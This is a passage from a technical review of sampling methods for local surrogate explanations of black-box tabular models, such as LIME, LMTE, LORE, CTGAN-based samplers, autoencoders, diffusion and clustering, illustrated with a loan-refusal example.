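Lahiri and Edakunni illustrate the method on an artificial dataset with two numerical columns and two classes. The black box is a support vector classifier, which can draw a curved boundary between classes, and it labels 99% of the data correctly. For one test point, they plot the samples from LMTE, LIME and LORE, an explanation method that finds its rows with a genetic algorithm. LMTE's samples closely follow the shape of the real data. The samples from LIME and LORE are scattered, and Lahiri and Edakunni describe them as noise that poorly reflects the area around the test point.

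LMTE's surrogate agreed with the black box on 96% of LMTE's samples. LIME's surrogate agreed on 90% of LIME's samples and failed to separate the classes in a region in the middle. This gap is only weak evidence about the samplers, because the surrogates were evaluated on different rows and LMTE's tree can approximate a curved boundary better than LIME's linear model can.

The plots are better evidence, but only of plausibility. They make LIME's neighbourhood look somewhat wider than it is, since LIME relies on its kernel for locality. With two columns and binning off, the default kernel reduces the spread of the samples by about 27%. Two numerical columns are also an easy case for LMTE, because the conditional vector has no categories to handle and the nearest rows in two dimensions are close to the test point.

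The nearest rows quickly get farther from the test point as columns are added. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows spread evenly and independently over every column's range. A cube that holds 20 of them, or 0.2%, covers 4.5% of each column's range if there are two columns, 54% if there are ten and 92% if there are 75. Lahiri and Edakunni explain a model trained on 10,000 loans with 75 numerical columns. Real columns are correlated, so real neighbours are closer than this calculation suggests, but 20 neighbours in such a table may still differ widely from one another.

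### Twenty rows and a batch size of 500

Lahiri and Edakunni say they have no principled way to choose $K$ or the number of training epochs (passes through the data), and leave both to future work. Their paper doesn't discuss the other weaknesses of training on so few rows. Those weaknesses follow from CTGAN's design and some arithmetic rather than from published tests of LMTE.

First, the amount of training depends on the number of rows. Xu and colleagues trained CTGAN for 300 epochs with batches of 500 rows, and the number of steps per epoch was the number of training rows divided by 500. Their smallest training set had 10,000 rows, which gave 20 steps per epoch and 6,000 in total. The documentation for SDV's *CTGANSynthesizer*, the usual way to run CTGAN today, lists the same defaults. With 20 rows, the formula gives 0.04 steps per epoch.

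When there are fewer rows than the batch size, the number of training steps depends on the code. Teras, an independent reimplementation with a default batch of 512, rounds the number of steps per epoch down. With 20 rows it takes no steps, however many epochs the user requests, and the generator keeps its random starting weights. NHS England's *CTGAN*, another adaptation, takes at least one step per epoch and shrinks the batch to the number of rows available. With 20 rows, it takes 300 steps in 300 epochs, a twentieth of the number used for the smallest dataset in the original benchmark. Code that takes one step per epoch but keeps the batch at 500 can fill it by drawing each row about 25 times.

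Lahiri and Edakunni do not report their batch size or number of epochs, so it is unclear how much they trained their generators. The official library was at version 0.2.1 when their paper appeared. Its release history, in SDV's *Create tabular synthetic data using a conditional GAN*, lists a 2021 change that let TVAE, a related model in the same library, train on tables with fewer rows than a batch. It lists no such change for CTGAN, which may not have needed one. A user can also set the batch size to 20, which satisfies SDV's rule that it be even and divisible by the pack size of ten. The critic then receives two packs of real rows per step.

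An untrained generator is easy to miss because even with random weights it produces incomes and ages in roughly the right range. CTGAN fits the Gaussian mixtures before it trains the networks, and these mixtures set the centre and scale of every numerical column. The generator has learned little if age and years in the job rise together among the 20 neighbours but not among the 500 synthetic rows, or if the share of renters in the synthetic rows is far from the neighbours' share. Another sign is that a new random seed produces quite different relationships between columns.

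### Copies and coincidences

Too much training causes the opposite problem. The Wasserstein distance between the generated rows and the training rows is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a generator that fully minimised it on 20 training rows would produce only those 20 rows. Limited training and the smoothness of the network usually prevent this, but every improvement in the loss moves the generator closer to copying the training rows.

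If the generator copies its training rows, the 500 synthetic rows amount to about 25 near-duplicates of each neighbour. The surrogate then has only 20 distinct rows to learn from, and the analyst could get the same information by querying the black box on the neighbours. Copying can also expose customers' records if anyone publishes the samples. *Data Plagiarism Index* (2024) treats copying as a privacy risk of tabular generative models and benchmarks models including CTGAN and Ads-GAN, which has a component meant to limit imitation of the training data.

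To detect copying, an analyst can measure the distance from each synthetic row to the closest of the 20 neighbours and compare it with the usual distance between one neighbour and the next. Copied rows are much closer to a neighbour than the neighbours are to each other. Mode collapse gives a similar result if the generator produces only rows close to one or two real rows, but then most of the 20 neighbours have no synthetic row near them.

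A generator that doesn't copy its training rows can still learn chance correlations. Among 20 rows, two unrelated columns will show a correlation stronger than 0.44 in either direction about 5% of the time. A table with 75 columns has 2,775 pairs, so around 140 would exceed that threshold by chance even if no two columns were related. A generator that reproduces the 20 neighbours well will also reproduce these correlations, and the surrogate may then struggle to separate the effects of two columns that are unrelated in the rest of the table.

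To check for this, the analyst can split the 40 nearest rows randomly in half, train the generator on one half and compare the synthetic rows with the other. A relationship that appears in the synthetic rows and the training half, but not in the held-out half, is probably a coincidence. The analyst can also use the split as a rough guide to the number of epochs, stopping when the synthetic rows begin to move closer to the training half than to the held-out half. SDV's documentation is less specific, saying that more epochs help up to a point that depends on the data, and that losses that don't settle may mean the data are unsuitable for CTGAN.

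### Categories and classes missing from the neighbours

CTGAN can't produce a category that is missing from its training rows. Suppose 3% of a bank's customers are self-employed. If the 20 neighbours were typical, there would be a 54% chance that none of them was self-employed, and then none of the 500 synthetic applicants would be either. This matters most when the refused applicant is self-employed. No synthetic row then has the applicant's own employment status, so the surrogate can't show its effect, even if it was the main reason for the refusal. LIME's default sampler is less prone to this problem because it draws on the whole table.

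A category that appears only once among the neighbours is also at risk. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so under Xu and colleagues' rule, taken literally, CTGAN never conditions on that category during training. Software can avoid this by adding one to each count before taking the logarithm. The problem would rarely arise in a table of 10,000 rows, but single appearances are common among 20. Comparing the category counts in the synthetic rows with those in the neighbours and the full table reveals both problems.

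Numerical columns have a similar limit, because SDV by default keeps each one within the range of the rows it trained on. If no neighbour earns more than 26,000, no synthetic applicant does, and the explanation can't show whether a higher income would have helped. For an applicant at the edge of the data, such as the bank's youngest customer, the neighbours may all lie on one side, which can leave the applicant outside the synthetic neighbourhood.

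The black box may also put all the neighbours in the same class. An applicant with a predicted default probability of 0.81 could easily have 20 neighbours between 0.6 and 0.95, all of whom the bank would refuse. Most or all of the synthetic rows will then be refusals too. For classification, LMTE fits logistic regressions at the leaves of its tree, and a logistic regression needs examples of both classes. A surrogate that always predicted "refuse" would match the black box on all or nearly all of these rows without explaining anything. A lopsided count of labels, such as 498 refusals and 2 approvals, is a sign of this problem. A larger $K$ may bring in some approved applicants, but it also widens the neighbourhood. Fitting the surrogate to probabilities instead of classes also helps if the probabilities vary.

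### Which rows count as nearest

Only step 1 makes LMTE local, so the distance measure strongly affects the explanation. Lahiri and Edakunni don't say which measure they used. They describe searching for neighbours before any scaling, and when columns are unscaled, the one with the largest numbers dominates the distance.

Suppose rows A and B from the loan example were real customers. A is two years older than the refused applicant and earns 19,000 more, while B is 23 years older and earns only 1,000 more. Both want loans within 2,000 of the applicant's. The straight-line distance to the applicant is about 19,100 for A and 1,800 for B, so B counts as about ten times nearer. B's 23-year age difference adds almost nothing to the distance because the differences in income and loan size can be in the thousands. The 20 neighbours would therefore match the applicant closely on income and loan size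 but hardly at all on age.

The synthetic rows would also have a narrow range of incomes and loans but a range of ages almost as wide as the whole table's. Scaling the columns before the search fixes this, but the analyst then has to decide how much a difference in category should count relative to, say, a difference of one standard deviation in income. Straight-line distance can't be computed on categories until they are encoded as numbers, and LMTE also does the encoding after the search.

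An advantage of using a fixed number of neighbours rather than a fixed radius is that the neighbourhood widens where data are sparse, so even an unusual applicant gets 20 rows. But those rows may be far away, and the resulting explanation looks no different from one based on close neighbours. Reporting the distance to the twentieth neighbour would let readers tell the difference.

### One network for every explanation

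LMTE trains a new CTGAN for each test point. In one set of experiments, Lahiri and Edakunni explained 25 predictions on each of seven datasets, which required training 175 CTGANs. They say the linear model tree's slow training on tables with many columns should be improved, but they don't report how long CTGAN takes to train. A bank that had to explain every refusal would need to train a CTGAN for each one, and would have no practical way to inspect every generator for the faults above.

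Each network also starts from random weights, so two analysts who use the same applicant, 20 neighbours and settings can get different synthetic rows and different explanations. A second applicant with nearly the same details also needs a newly trained network, and may have a few different neighbours. An analyst can check how much the random weights matter for a given applicant by training the generator several times on the same neighbours and comparing the samples, but this multiplies the training time again.

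## Drawing local samples from a generator trained on the whole table

An analyst can train one generator on the whole table and reuse it, instead of training a network for every applicant. The training data then has thousands of rows instead of 20 and includes nearly every category, and the analyst has to check only one generator. That check still matters because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, realistic artificial rows require "an additional model whose own validity must be verified".

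By default, a generator trained on the whole table produces the same mix of rows for the refused 24-year-old as for a 60-year-old homeowner. Published methods make the rows local in different ways, and they define "near" differently.

### Fixing the applicant's categories

CTGAN can generate rows with a requested category. Saito, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, used this to tie the samples to the test point:

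1. Train CTGAN once on the whole table.
2. Build a conditional vector from the test point's own categories and generate rows with it.
3. Score each row with the critic left over from training, and discard rows that score below a threshold $\tau$.
4. Label the remaining rows with the black box and fit a linear surrogate.

If the refused applicant rents and has a permanent job, CTGAN should produce renters with permanent jobs. Saito and colleagues state a stricter goal, which is to make the generated row $g(x)$ as realistic as possible while keeping it within a distance $\delta$ of the test point:

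$$\text{maximise } c(g(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x - g(x)| \le \delta$$

Here $c$ is a score for realism. The procedure doesn't enforce the distance limit for numerical columns, so the renters can be 24 or 64 and earn any income that renters earn. In a table with no categorical columns, every test point would get the same neighbourhood. Communities and Crime, one of the paper's three datasets, consists of 100 socio-economic and law-enforcement measurements, so conditioning probably had little effect there.

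Saito and colleagues plot the numerical columns of COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. LIME's samples cluster in a small area, while CTGAN's spread out like the real data. This spread is a sign of realism, as Saito and colleagues say, but it also shows that CTGAN's samples are less local than LIME's.

If the categories are fixed so that every synthetic applicant rents, the surrogate can't estimate how renting affects the prediction. The conditioning may be looser in practice. The five generated COMPAS rows shown in the paper include both values of the race column, so either the generator didn't follow the condition strictly or the rows were for different test points.

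The generated rows may not have all the requested categories. During training, CTGAN receives one requested category at a time, whereas Saito and colleagues' vector requests one in every categorical column at once. They don't describe changing the training to match, so with several categorical columns, the generator gets a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Counting the rows that have all the requested categories would show how often the conditioning fails.

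The critic's filter makes the samples more plausible but not more local. Its threshold $\tau$ is also hard to choose, because CTGAN's critic learns only from differences between scores, so no particular score means "realistic". Saito and colleagues don't report the value they used. One option is to score some real rows and discard synthetic rows that score below, say, the 5th percentile of the real scores. The analyst also has to turn packing off before training, since a critic trained on packs of ten can't score a single row.

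Saito and colleagues measured *precision* to compare the quality of their explanations with LIME's. They took rows that share the features listed as influential in an explanation, and counted how often the black box gave those rows the same class as the test point.

| Dataset | LIME | CTGAN with the test point's categories |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 71.49% | 73.27% |
| German Credit | 74.58% | 77.89% |
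| Communities and Crime | 82.87% | 80.64% |

Saito and colleagues call the two methods comparable, which is fair because the differences are small and go in both directions. Precision is also a crude measure. If a black box puts 80% of all rows in one class, an explanation based on irrelevant features will still score about 80% for test points in that class. The comparison has no separate figures for the version with the critic's filter, but the paper's other experiments do. Those experiments used models built to conceal a bias, and the filtered version ranked the biased column among the most important ones more often than LIME did.

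### Weighting rows from the whole table

In *Enhancing Model Explainability with CTGAN-LIME* (Badhon, Chakrabortty and Anavatti, 2024), only the kernel weights make the explanation local. A pre-trained CTGAN generates rows, the black box labels them, and a ridge regression fits the labels, weighting each row by its similarity to the test point. The paper describes the rows as lying around the test point, but its algorithm has no step that places them there. Saito and colleagues also call their method CTGAN-LIME, so the name alone doesn't identify the sampler.

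Which samples count as "near" then depends entirely on the kernel's bandwidth, which the paper doesn't give. The three datasets in the paper have 10 to 13 columns. If the bandwidth is LIME's default and the columns are roughly Gaussian, multiplying the sampling density by the kernel would move the centre of the effective neighbourhood only 12% to 15% of the way from the column means to the test point. Two very different patients would then get nearly the same explanation, because their neighbourhoods would largely overlap.

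A narrower kernel discards most of the rows, but a generator can always produce more. However, with a bandwidth of 0.5 and 20 independent columns, a million rows are equivalent to only about 37 equally weighted ones for a test point at the centre of the data. The loss is smaller when the columns are correlated. The analyst can also make fewer queries by computing the weights first and running the black box only on rows that carry some weight.

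Badhon and colleagues also want the neighbourhood to be balanced between classes. They say that CTGAN's conditional vector achieves this, but don't explain how. If the true outcome is one of the table's columns, an analyst can have CTGAN generate each outcome half the time, but the surrogate learns from the black box's predictions, which may still be unbalanced near the test point. Balancing also changes the sampler's density, so the surrogate gives more weight to the kinds of customer who have the rarer outcome.

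The experiments covered heart disease, red wine and census income, with five kinds of black box. Badhon and colleagues report better fidelity and stability than LIME, but only in charts, which makes the size of the improvement hard to judge. They describe their fidelity measure as mean squared error, yet the printed formula has no square:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i' - f_i)$$

where $f_i'$ is the surrogate's output for row $i$ and $f_i$ the black box's. Positive and negative errors cancel in this sum, and a regression with an ordinary intercept makes its weighted average error zero however badly it fits. This is probably a misprint, but without figures a reader can't check.

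### Moving through a latent space

An autoencoder offers another way to define "near". Its *encoder* compresses a row into a short list of numbers, the *latent code*, and its *decoder* turns a code back into a row. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) encodes each row as a small Gaussian cloud of codes with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\Vert\,N(0,1)\big)$$

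The first term penalises the difference between the row $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises clouds that differ from a standard Gaussian. This discourages gaps between the clouds, so a code close to a real row's code should also decode to a plausible row.

Schockaert, Macher and Schmitz (2020), in *VAE-LIME*, built a sampler on this property for a model that predicts the temperature of molten iron from a blast furnace. They encode the test point, draw new codes from a Gaussian around its code, and decode them into rows. The weight of each row is 1 minus the Gower distance between its code and the test point's. (Gower distance averages the differences in each dimension after dividing each by its range.)

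On 50 predictions, the medians were:

| Measure | LIME | VAE-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on the method's own samples | 20.28 | 6.79 |
| $R^2$ on the method's own samples | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Absolute error at the test point | 0.60 | 0.025 |

Only the last row compares the two surrogates at the same point. The other rows could favour VAE-LIME simply because its samples were easier to fit. VAE-LIME's surrogate probably didn't have a much narrower range of temperatures to reproduce, because dividing the squared error by $1 - R^2$, which roughly estimates the variance of the black box's outputs, gives about 290 for LIME and 340 for VAE-LIME. But its samples could still be easier to fit because they keep the correlations between furnace measurements, which leaves fewer independent directions in which the black box can curve.

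For one prediction, Schockaert and colleagues list the ten most important variables under each method, and only five appear in both lists. A process engineer would get substantially different advice depending on the sampler. The better fit doesn't show which list is right, and Schockaert and colleagues say a proper validation needs an absolute reference.

Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, offer a choice of three samplers for numerical data, each with a radius $r$:

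- The density version finds the real rows within distance $r$ of the test point, picks one at random and adds Gaussian noise to it.
- The PCA version does the same after principal component analysis, which replaces the columns with a smaller number of combinations that capture most of the variation. It then converts the new rows back to the original columns.
- The VAE version adds a uniform random number between $-r$ and $r$ to each number in the test point's latent code, then decodes the result.

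The density version needs real rows inside the radius, and for an unusual applicant there may be none. The VAE version always produces rows, but $r$ doesn't correspond to a fixed distance in the original columns. The same step in the latent space may change one applicant's income by 500 and another's by 10,000. An analyst who wants comparable neighbourhoods should therefore measure distances after decoding.

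MeLIME's tests on tables are small and leave out the VAE version, which is tested only on images of handwritten digits. The density version explained a neural network that predicts the length of a spiral from two coordinates. At the test point, (0, 8), the curve runs almost parallel to the $x_1$ axis, and lowering $x_1$ by one unit adds about one unit of length, so the right answer is known. MeLIME correctly gave $x_1$ the greater importance, while LIME, whose samples fell between the arms of the spiral, favoured $x_2$. The PCA version explained a black box's prediction for one flower in the Iris dataset. The surrogate's prediction differed from the black box's by at most 0.04, compared with about 0.12 for LIME.

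MeLIME draws rows in batches and refits the surrogate after each one until the fitting error and the coefficients stop changing much. This rule works with any sampler, but it can stop too early because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. After 100 batches, another batch typically changes a coefficient by only about a tenth of its remaining sampling error.

### Why decoded rows can blur the coefficients

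Latent sampling makes it harder to separate correlated columns. Let $D$ be the decoder, $z^*$ the test point's code and $\delta$ a small step. Then

$$D(z^* + \delta) \approx D(z^*) + J\delta$$

where $J$ is a matrix with one row for each column of the table and one column for each latent number. A linear surrogate with coefficients $\beta$ changes by $\beta^\top J\delta$ over this step, so the fit depends on $\beta$ only through $\beta^\top J$. With ten table columns and three latent numbers, the samples determine three combinations of the coefficients and leave the other seven free.

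Suppose that in every decoded applicant, two more years of age come with one more year in the job. The black box lowers the risk by 0.01 per year of age and ignores time in the job. A surrogate that assigns −0.01 per year to age fits perfectly, but so does one that assigns −0.02 per year to time in the job and nothing to age. A ridge regression on standardised columns would split the effect equally between them, and measuring fidelity on these samples can't reveal the mistake.

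MeLIME's PCA version has the same problem, beyond any correlations already in the data, whenever the analyst keeps fewer components than there are columns. Its VAE version may be less affected because, as written, it draws each row from a distribution that the decoder outputs, which adds some independent variation to the columns. A decoder that returns only its best reconstruction does not add this variation.

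The decoded neighbourhood may also be in the wrong place, because it surrounds the test point's reconstruction, and a VAE tends to reconstruct unusual rows as more ordinary ones. Before fitting a surrogate, an analyst can encode and decode the refused applicant and query the black box on the result. If the prediction falls from 0.81 to 0.65, the samples surround a row that differs from the applicant's in ways that affect the prediction.

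Yasui and Sato (2025), in *Improving Local Fidelity and Interpretability of LIME*, changed only LIME's sampling step. They used a conditional VAE, which gives the network information besides the latent code. Because nothing else changed, a difference in results is easier to attribute to the sampler than in studies that also replace the surrogate. They report better fidelity and interpretability than existing methods on classification tasks. Stability and running time were good, but not as good as those of methods designed for stability or speed. The code is public.

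### An autoencoder that only sets the weights

*ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019) uses an autoencoder only to measure distances, not to generate samples. It draws a large set of rows from a Gaussian in advance, so they are no more realistic than LIME's. For each test point, it drops the rows whose latent codes are too far from the point's and weights the rest by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the latent distance.

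ALIME's latent distance also doesn't reliably remove off-distribution samples. An autoencoder compresses rows by discarding variation that real rows rarely show, and impossible rows often differ from real ones in that discarded variation. If age and years in the job nearly always rise together, the encoder may keep a single number for both. A 21-year-old with 27 years in the job could then get the same code as a plausible 36-year-old with 13 years. ALIME doesn't compare each row with its reconstruction, which would catch such cases because the decoder would return the plausible version.

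Shankaranarayana and Runje tested ALIME on three small medical datasets of 155 to 699 patients each. They report, again only in charts, that ALIME had better fidelity than LIME and that its coefficients varied less over ten runs. They ran the stability test on one randomly chosen patient per dataset and drew a new set of rows for each run, so the improvement can't come from reusing the same rows. In ordinary use, ALIME reuses its initial set of rows, so repeated explanations of the same patient agree exactly, even if a different initial set would have produced another explanation.

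### Adding noise to a row and removing it again

Diffusion models could control distance from the test point more directly. Training adds noise to real rows in many small steps, and a neural network learns to reverse those steps. To create a new row, the network normally starts from pure noise. If it starts from a partly noised test point instead, some of that point's information survives, so the denoised row should be a neighbour.

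Diffusion models have already been used to perturb images for explanations. *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which makes LIME's altered images more realistic by filling in the hidden parts, describes these diffusion-based methods as requiring more computation than its own. For tables, published explanation methods that use diffusion generate *counterfactuals*, rows similar to the test point that the black box puts in a different class. No published method seems to fit a surrogate to table rows that have been partly noised and then denoised, so the sampler described here is an untested combination of existing parts.

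The noising formulas are in Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. After $t$ steps, the numerical columns of a row $x$ become

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, I)$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the steps accumulate. A categorical column with $K$ options keeps its value with probability $\bar\alpha_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)/K$. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, for example, an applicant who rents would still rent 93% of the time if there are three types of housing. The network may then revise the category to suit the other columns. Unlike rows with fixed categories, these rows let the surrogate estimate what renting does.

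To see how far the rows move, take independent standardised Gaussian columns and a network that reverses the noise perfectly. Given $x_t$, it draws a new value with mean $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t$ and variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$. Combining this with the noising formula gives neighbours with

$$\text{mean } \bar\alpha_t\,x, \qquad \text{variance } 1-\bar\alpha_t^2$$

| $\bar\alpha_t$ | Position of the centre, from the mean (0%) to the test point (100%) | Standard deviation per column | Typical distance with 20 columns |
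|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| 0.975 | 97.5% | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.87 | 4.5 |

For $d$ columns, the typical distance averaged over test points is $\sqrt{2d(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$, so an analyst can choose a distance and solve for the amount of noise. Weighting rows from the whole table to get the same standard deviation of 0.44 would put the centre at 81% instead of 90% and waste most of the rows. The formula is only a starting point because real columns aren't independent Gaussians, so the analyst should measure the distances actually obtained.

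Zhang and colleagues' own method also starts from a noised input, but at each cleaning step it uses the black box's gradients to push the row towards the other class. A sampler for surrogates would leave out this push, so it could work with a black box that can only be queried. To keep a column fixed, the method resets it at every step to a noised copy of the test point's value, and the network adapts the remaining columns to it. This works for both numerical and categorical columns, whereas CTGAN's conditional vector can fix only categorical ones.

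Computing time should be manageable. Zhang and colleagues generated 100 counterfactuals in 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and at that rate 5,000 rows would take 15 to 25 seconds. Generating neighbours should take less time because it needs no gradients and only part of the cleaning.

Unusual test points are likely to cause trouble, because the network can't separate an unusual value from noise. Suppose two columns nearly always move together, so that their difference has a variance of only 0.05 in the real data. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, the neighbours would retain on average only 18% of a test point's departure from the usual difference. If that departure caused the refusal, most of the neighbours would lack it. Adding less noise preserves more of the departure but leaves less variation for the surrogate to fit.

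### Needs, costs and failures

All these approaches need a table of real rows, which somebody who can only query the bank's model may not have. Otherwise they differ as follows:

| Approach | What "near" means | What it needs | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN with fixed categories (Saito and colleagues) | Same categories | Categorical columns and a threshold for the critic | Training one CTGAN | Numerical columns range freely; effects of fixed categories disappear |
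| CTGAN with distance weights (Badhon and colleagues) | Short distance between rows | A bandwidth | Training one CTGAN, then drawing many rows that get little weight | Many columns; wide kernels give nearly global explanations |
| Noise around nearby real rows, with or without PCA (Botari and colleagues) | Close to a real row within the radius | Real rows near the test point | Little training, but a search for each test point | Sparse regions; PCA can make columns inseparable |
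| Steps in a VAE's latent space (Schockaert and colleagues; Botari and colleagues) | Similar latent codes | Accurate reconstruction of the test point | Training one VAE | Unusual rows; correlated columns share credit |
| Gaussian rows with latent weights (Shankaranarayana and Runje) | Similar latent codes | A large set of rows drawn in advance | Training one autoencoder | Impossible rows can keep high weights |
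| Partial noising and denoising (untested with surrogates) | A chosen amount of noise | A tabular diffusion model | Training the model, then many network steps per batch of rows | Unusual combinations drift back to common ones |

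## Sampling with genetic search, clusters or a causal graph

An analyst who can query the bank's model but has no table of real applicants can't train a generative model. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) can still work, because it finds its rows by trial and error. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) designed it to need only the range of values each column allows, though it also uses how common those values are if that is known.

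### Evolving rows near the test point

LORE uses a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidates, keeps the best and forms new candidates from them. Here each candidate is a row. The algorithm runs twice, once to find rows that the black box puts in the test point's class and once to find rows in the other class. The two runs score a row $z$ as follows:

$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z) = \mathbf{1}[f(z)=f(x)] + \big(1-d(x,z)\big) - \mathbf{1}[z=x]$$

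$$\text{fitness}_{\neq}(z) = \mathbf{1}[f(z)\neq f(x)] + \big(1-d(x,z)\big) - \mathbf{1}[z=x]$$

In these formulas, $f$ returns a class, $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. For a table with both categorical and numerical columns, $d$ combines the mismatches in the categorical columns with a normalised Euclidean distance over the numerical ones, weighting each part by its number of columns.

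In the run for refused rows, a refused row at distance 0.1 from the refused loan applicant scores 1.9, and an approved row at the same distance scores 0.9. The applicant's own row scores 1 because the last term penalises copies. The class term can change the score as much as the distance term can, so a new row with the required class scores higher than any row without it, however close that row is to the applicant.

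With the default settings, each run works like this:

1. Start with 500 copies of the test point.
2. Select the rows with the highest scores.
3. Apply *crossover* with probability 0.5: take two parent rows, pick two columns at random and swap the parents' values in those columns.
4. Apply *mutation* with probability 0.2: replace some of a row's values with random draws from the distributions of those columns.
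5. Query the black box, score the new rows and return to step 2. After ten generations, return the best rows.

Crossover has no effect at first because the rows are identical, so all the variety comes from mutation. Later, it can combine useful changes by swapping values between rows, such as a higher income from one and a smaller loan from another.

The two runs together give 1,000 rows, but scoring every generation can take about 10,000 queries. That is twice LIME's default, which matters if the supplier charges per query. Mutation draws each column separately, so it can produce the 21-year-old with 27 years in the same job. Selection tends to remove such rows when they are far from the applicant, but the score has no term for plausibility.

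### Why half the rows come from each class

LORE's surrogate is a decision tree, which is grown by repeatedly splitting the data on whichever column best separates the classes. If 98% of the synthetic applicants are refusals, a tree with no splits can predict refusal for everyone and be right 98% of the time. C4.5, the algorithm LORE uses to grow the tree, scores splits by how much they reduce entropy, a measure of how mixed the classes are. A 98:2 mixture has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so even a perfect split gains little. An even mixture has an entropy of 1 bit, and a tree with no splits is right only half the time.

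The tree also needs approved rows because LORE explains what would change the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a bank refuses a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, and the tree's rule is to refuse clerks aged up to 25 with incomes up to 900. LORE then reports the approval branches whose conditions the clerk comes closest to meeting, such as the one with the same conditions except an income above 900. With very few approved rows in the neighbourhood, the tree would have few such branches.

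Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE's sampler with simpler ones on three datasets and three kinds of black box. The table below shows how often the tree agreed with the black box at the test point and at a *counterfactual row*, which is the test point after the smallest change that reverses the tree's decision.

| Neighbourhood | Agreement at the test point | Agreement at the counterfactual row |
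|---|---|---|
| LORE's genetic search | 0.962 | 0.588 |
| 100 nearest real rows | 0.924 | 0.349 |
| Nearest real rows plus random rows | 0.946 | 0.494 |
| The same, balanced by repeating rows | 0.968 | 0.491 |

Repeating rows until the classes were equal did as well as the genetic search at the test point. Much of LORE's accuracy there may therefore come from balanced classes, which any sampler can produce. The genetic search helped more with counterfactual rows, but even with LORE the tree's prediction differed from the black box's on about four in ten of them, so an applicant who made the changes LORE proposed would often be refused again.

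The fitness functions may be one reason. They draw approved rows towards the nearest part of the decision boundary, but refused rows towards the applicant, wherever the boundary is. Suppose the refused rows have incomes up to 24,000 and the approved rows start at 30,000. The tree's threshold can then fall anywhere in between without misclassifying a row. If the threshold is 25,000 but the black box requires 29,000, advice to raise income to 25,000 fails. *ABLE* avoids this problem because its pairs of points close in on the boundary from both sides.

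### Using only real rows

DLIME removes the randomness by not generating any rows. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, select the neighbourhood from the training data:

1. Treat every row as its own cluster, then merge the two most similar clusters, and repeat until one cluster remains.
2. Look for the largest jump in distance between successive merges, and cut the hierarchy there.
3. Find the training row nearest to the test point.
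4. Fit a linear regression to all the rows in that row's cluster.

None of these steps uses random numbers, and Zafar and Khan got the same explanation in all ten runs on each of three medical datasets. But the neighbourhood is limited to the rows in the cluster, which may not be close to the test point. In all three datasets, cutting the hierarchy at the largest jump left two clusters, so an average neighbourhood was half the training data. Cutting lower would give closer rows, but fewer of them.

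On the hepatitis dataset, DLIME can have very few rows for its regression. Only 80 of the 155 patients had complete records, and Zafar and Khan trained on 64 of those (80%). With two clusters, at least one has no more than 32 patients, and its regression has to estimate the effects of about 20 columns from them. Unlike LIME's users, DLIME's users can't reduce sampling noise by drawing more rows, and a hospital that had treated different patients might have got a different explanation.

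It is also unclear how DLIME would give different explanations to patients in the same cluster. The printed algorithm fits the regression to each row's distance from the test point instead of the black box's predictions. This is presumably a mistake, and the distances may be meant as weights. Without weights, all patients in the same cluster would get the same explanation.

### Clustering generated rows

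Rasouli and Yu, in *EXPLAN*, combine clustering with generated rows and balanced classes. Their sampler has four steps:

1. Draw 3,000 rows from the distribution of the training data and train a random forest to imitate the black box on them. Use the forest to estimate how much each value contributes to a prediction. Where a row's value differs from the test point's but contributes about the same, replace it with the test point's value.
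2. Split the rows by class and add the test point to each group. Divide each group into two clusters and keep the one that contains the test point. Repeat this as long as that cluster has at least 250 rows.
3. If one class has fewer rows, add more with SMOTE, which picks a row $x_i$ and one of its neighbours $x_k$ and creates $x_i + \lambda(x_k - x_i)$, with $\lambda$ random between 0 and 1.
4. Label the rows with the black box and fit a decision tree.

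The first step brings rows closer while changing little that affects the prediction. For example, if being 40 and being 24 affect the forest's output equally, it changes a 40-year-old's age in the sample to 24. The second step lets the number of rows vary with the data, whereas a nearest-neighbour search returns the same number for every test point. SMOTE, like *ABLE*'s attacks, can create rows that lie between two categories.

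Rasouli and Yu criticise LORE for producing rows that differ in only a few columns. To test this, they computed how much each column varied relative to its mean, and how unequal those figures were across columns. On German Credit, inequality was about 2.3 for LORE and 0.5 for EXPLAN. A decision tree can't split usefully on a column that hardly varies, so if an applicant could get a loan either by earning more or by borrowing less, LORE might find only one of these. The measure is crude, since a column's variation relative to its mean depends on where its scale starts, but the gap was also large on the other two datasets.

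EXPLAN took about 2.0 seconds per explanation in these tests, close to LIME's 1.9, while LORE took 5.5.

### Recomputing the columns that depend on others

SMOTE and mutation don't account for why columns are related. CALIME (Causality-Aware LIME) uses a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each column to the columns it directly influences, to do this. Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, introduce it with the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 24-year-old who has a high-school education, an income of 800 and a 20-hour working week. LIME might report that education mattered most, based on synthetic rows that could include 24-year-olds with doctorates, who would be very rare if education depends on age.

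CALIME would handle this bank's data as follows:

1. Discover the graph from a table of real customers. Here it has one arrow, from age to education.
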